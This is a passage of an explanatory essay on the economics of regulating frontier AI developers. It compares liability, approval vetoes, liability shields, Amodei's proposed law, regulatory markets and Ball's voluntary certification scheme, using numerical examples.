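The table uses the two companies from the earlier example, one able to cause harm of 25 and the other 225. It shows the average cost of care and harm, so lower is better.

| Chance of a suit | Liability alone | Standard alone | Both | Best standard when both apply |
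|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.2 | 21.4 | 19.9 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 24.0 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 10.2 |

When half of accidents lead to a suit, the threat of damages makes the more dangerous company spend 9.6 on care. The standard then only has to fit the safer company, so the regulator can lower it from 10.2 to 4.0. When only a quarter do, the more dangerous company would spend 6.5 without a standard, so the regulator does better to keep the standard at 10.2, and liability adds nothing. In this example, lowering the standard becomes the better choice once the chance of a suit rises above about 33%.

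Shavell proved that the same pattern holds in general. Using regulation and liability together is best when liability is somewhat weak, and the best regulatory standard is then usually lower than it would be without liability. Regulation alone does just as well if liability is very weak, and no standard is needed if liability works perfectly.

Weak liability can be more useful when a regulator decides on release, because it can combine with an application fee to deter developers of high-risk models. A developer whose high-risk model has a 30% chance of approval expects to earn 3 by applying. A fee of 2 wouldn't deter it. Effective damages of 6 wouldn't either, since they are far below the 16.7 needed to deter it without a regulator. With both, it expects to earn only 0.3 × (10 − 0.6 × 6), or 1.9, before the fee of 2, so it doesn't apply. Developers with low-risk and medium-risk models still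 apply. The average value rises from 10.8 with either measure alone to 12.6 with both.

### Should approval protect a developer from suits?

A company may feel that a regulator's approval should protect it from lawsuits, a protection lawyers call preemption. American law sometimes grants it. The Supreme Court decided in 2008 that federal approval protected the maker of a medical device from suits under state law, but in 2009 that it did not protect the maker of a drug.

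Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, work out when a shield makes sense. In their model, a company pays to test a product, and everyone sees the results. Before release, the company can keep testing, give up or launch the product. After release, people keep learning about the product until somebody withdraws it. An ideal planner would track the probability that the product is good. It would release the product if that probability rose above a high threshold and abandon it if the probability fell below a low one. After release, it would withdraw the product if the probability fell below a threshold between those two.

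The company earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so without rules it would launch at once and never withdraw. The government can make the company pay damages while a bad product is on sale, or it can order withdrawals, or it can control both approval and withdrawal. The best choice depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company.

If the developer captures the whole benefit, full damages achieve the first best without a regulator. If other people get much of the benefit, damages make the developer test too little. In the numerical example, effective damages of 33.3 would make the developer's gain or loss from each kind of model a third of society's. The developer would then make the right release decision whenever it knew the risk. But a test that reveals the risk would be worth only 2.0 to the developer and 6.0 to society. If the test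 cost 4, the developer would skip it and release everything.

A regulator that controls approval and withdrawal still leaves the company to decide how long to keep testing before giving up. A company that would capture most of the benefit and bear none of the harm keeps testing unpromising products for too long. The threat of damages corrects this, and the regulator can then use the same thresholds as an ideal planner. A company that would capture little of the benefit gives up too early, and damages make that worse. So Henry and colleagues find that approval should shield a company from lawsuits only when a good product brings large benefits to others. In that case, the regulator should also approve more readily and withdraw less readily than the ideal planner would.

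They see this leniency in aviation. The US aviation regulator lets manufacturers certify much of their own work, and a 2015 government audit found that one manufacturer had approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX went from first flight to certification in 394 days. After two crashes, the government grounded the plane because neither Boeing nor the airlines had done so voluntarily. Boeing could still expect lawsuits from the victims' families.

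Liability gives a frontier developer a reason to act on what it knows and the regulator doesn't. The economic model behind the liability shield leaves this out because it assumes that test results are public and that the regulator serves only society, so liability's only use is to discourage excessive testing. Under that model, frontier AI seems to qualify for a shield, since users in the numerical example get 20 of the 30 in benefits. But suppose the regulator catches 70% of high-risk models and wrongly blocks 10% of the others. If effective damages are between 16.7 and 40, developers submit no high-risk models, and the average value is 12.6. With a shield, they submit every model, and the average is 10.8.

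Shielding companies from lawsuits does better only if lawsuits would also deter them from releasing medium-risk models and the regulator catches more than 77.5% of the high-risk ones. The worry that companies will give up too early is also weaker here, because testing a frontier model costs little compared with developing it.

### Amodei's outline

On November 30, 2026, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law that would combine a veto, disclosure and liability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier.

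Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a proposed law that would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model, begin using one internally, or release one. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.

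The outline does well on several of the conditions above. Testing would be compulsory, and the veto would cover internal models as well as releases. Embedded evaluators could see evidence that the company left out of its reports, which should help the regulator catch more of the dangerous models without raising more false alarms.

It offers less to outsiders who want to protect themselves. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, says the plan would require public disclosure of serious incidents but send some sensitive material only to evaluators or regulators. That protects secrets, but someone must then tell hospitals in time that a dangerous model is coming. The waiting period wouldn't give them that time, because it restricts a company's use of a model in its own research and doesn't delay the public release.

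Amodei's outline also gives no values for its most difficult numbers, the capability thresholds above which a developer would have to show better safeguards. An agency would set these thresholds, and the balance between missed dangers and false alarms depends on them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger thezvi supports the assessments but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game.

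In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." Companies would pay damages if they failed to take reasonable care. Under this negligence rule, a developer with good safeguards can escape liability for a dangerous release, but a regulator that rules on the release itself would partly close that gap. Federal law would also set a minimum that states could exceed.

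An earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have given the final decision to a judge. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi reports that the company said it wanted the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Requiring a court's approval would make a politically motivated block harder, which matters after the unexplained export order of June 2026. It would also take longer, so the law would need to specify whether the developer could release the model while the court was deciding, and it would have to prohibit releasing open weights during that time.

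Some critics want much more than this. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

### The "regulatory capture" objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He argued that the rules would create fixed costs that large companies can absorb but makers of small, customised models can't (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

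The cost of a review can indeed keep a harmless model off the market. Suppose a review costs 2. The developer in the numerical example can pay that out of its profit of 10. A small company whose harmless model would earn it 1 and bring users benefits of 2 can't, so nobody gets the model. But Amodei's outline exempts such companies. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework Anthropic published in June applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

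Under the exemption, a company below the revenue threshold could publish the weights of a model that a larger company would need permission to release. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and modify. A short, cheap test of dangerous abilities, with a full review only for models that score highly on it, would match oversight to the danger better than a revenue threshold.

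Sacks made a broader case in a September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission, that they already faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that an approval process shouldn't replace that liability. Amodei agrees with the last point. The claim about existing liability is less certain because the courts haven't yet confirmed it. And two companies that slow down voluntarily can't stop a third from releasing a dangerous model.

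He is strongest when he disputes the independence of METR, the evaluator whose researcher tested Anthropic's internal security. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, adds that METR gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The piece also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

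None of this proves that either evaluator has been lenient with Anthropic, but a veto's value depends heavily on how strict the evaluators are. If the regulator relied on lenient evaluators and caught only 40% of high-risk models while still wrongly blocking 10% of the others, the veto and disclosure together would be worth 10.8, slightly less than disclosure alone. A law could reduce that risk by charging every developer a fee and having the government choose and pay the evaluators.

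### Private regulators that developers must hire

Some proposals would create a whole industry of evaluators. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, suggest that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company covered by the rules would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. (Both had ties to developers when they wrote the paper, Hadfield to OpenAI and Clark to Anthropic.)

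They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while voluntary industry standards aren't accountable to voters. Private regulators could pay for better staff and invent better tests, such as automated monitoring of a company's systems. They could also work in many countries, with a licence from each. In the numerical example, competition would give private regulators a reason to catch more dangerous models with fewer false alarms.

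But the developer chooses which regulator to hire, and it would prefer one that approves everything. The scheme therefore depends on the government noticing which regulators are lenient. The government can do this when harms are frequent. One example Hadfield and Clark give of a measurable outcome is how often a company approves fraudulent transactions, and a bank would produce plenty of data on that.

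Serious misuse of frontier models is too rare for a government to judge private regulators by counting incidents. Suppose two regulators each review ten models a year from the original mix and wrongly block 10% of the good ones, but one catches 80% of high-risk models and the other only 40%. The models approved by the first would lead to an average of 1.1 serious incidents a year, and those approved by the second to 1.6. Using incident counts alone, the government would need more than 30 years of records to tell the two regulators apart with ordinary statistical confidence. It could instead send each regulator some models it already knew were dangerous, without saying which ones, and see how many each caught.

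The Institute for Security and Technology observes that there are only about five frontier companies, so using government testers might be faster than building a private industry from nothing. Hadfield and Clark themselves don't think regulatory markets suit every case.

The Frontier Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let a new Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such a narrow power should produce few false alarms, and the calculation above suggests that it could work well alongside disclosure. The power would suit hosted models better than open weights, because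 a suspension would come too late for weights that are already public.

### Voluntary oversight in exchange for a shield

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes making private oversight optional and rewarding developers who accept it. A government commission would license several private bodies, which would set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A certified developer couldn't be sued for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. It would lose that protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body revoked its certificate. The government could revoke the licence of a careless private body.

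Ball thinks courts are the wrong place to deal with misuse of a technology as general as AI. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and nobody blames the electricity supplier for a crime committed with a computer. He argues that people can use intelligence for almost anything, so it is hard to say which misuses a developer could not have foreseen. He also worries that plaintiffs will sue whoever has the most money, and that one bad ruling could set back the American AI industry in its competition with China.

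His comparison with other industries partly weakens his argument. As he says, many of the companies that have such protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. They can't opt out of that regulation, whereas an AI developer could opt out of the regulation he proposes.

The choice matters because the shield is worth most to the developers who have the most to fear from lawsuits. Suppose effective damages are 30, an audit costs 2, and the auditor certifies 30% of high-risk models and 90% of the others. A developer with a low-risk model expects to pay 1.5 in damages, so it skips the audit. A developer with a medium-risk model expects to pay 7.5, so it applies. A developer with a high-risk model wouldn't release it without a certificate, but a 30% chance of a profit of 10 is worth more than the audit costs, so it applies too. The average value falls from 14.0 under liability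 alone to 12.2, before counting the cost of the audits.

If effective damages were only 10, developers would release every model anyway, and only those with medium-risk models would pay for an audit. The average would stay at 8.0. So the shield is least attractive to developers when the threat of lawsuits is weak, which is when oversight is most needed.

In these figures, the audit only sorts finished models, but Ball wants the private bodies to raise standards throughout the company. If a developer improved its safeguards to earn the certificate, and this cut a high-risk model's probability of misuse from 0.60 to 0.25, a model that should not have been released would become worth 5. This is the best argument for the scheme, and it depends on how demanding the auditors are. Ball expects competition among the private bodies to keep costs down, but it could also lower standards, which is why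 he would let the government revoke their licences.

The exception for deceit is valuable because it preserves a penalty for hiding test results, but it would be hard to use. A victim would usually need a plausible claim of deceit or recklessness before a judge allowed a search of the company's files, and the evidence for that claim would often be in those files.

The shield would also leave many victims with nobody to sue except a criminal they may never find. Ball is right that lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims, since only about half of the money reaches them, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries. But that programme pays people who can't easily sue vaccine makers, whereas Ball's outline takes away the lawsuits without creating a compensation fund.
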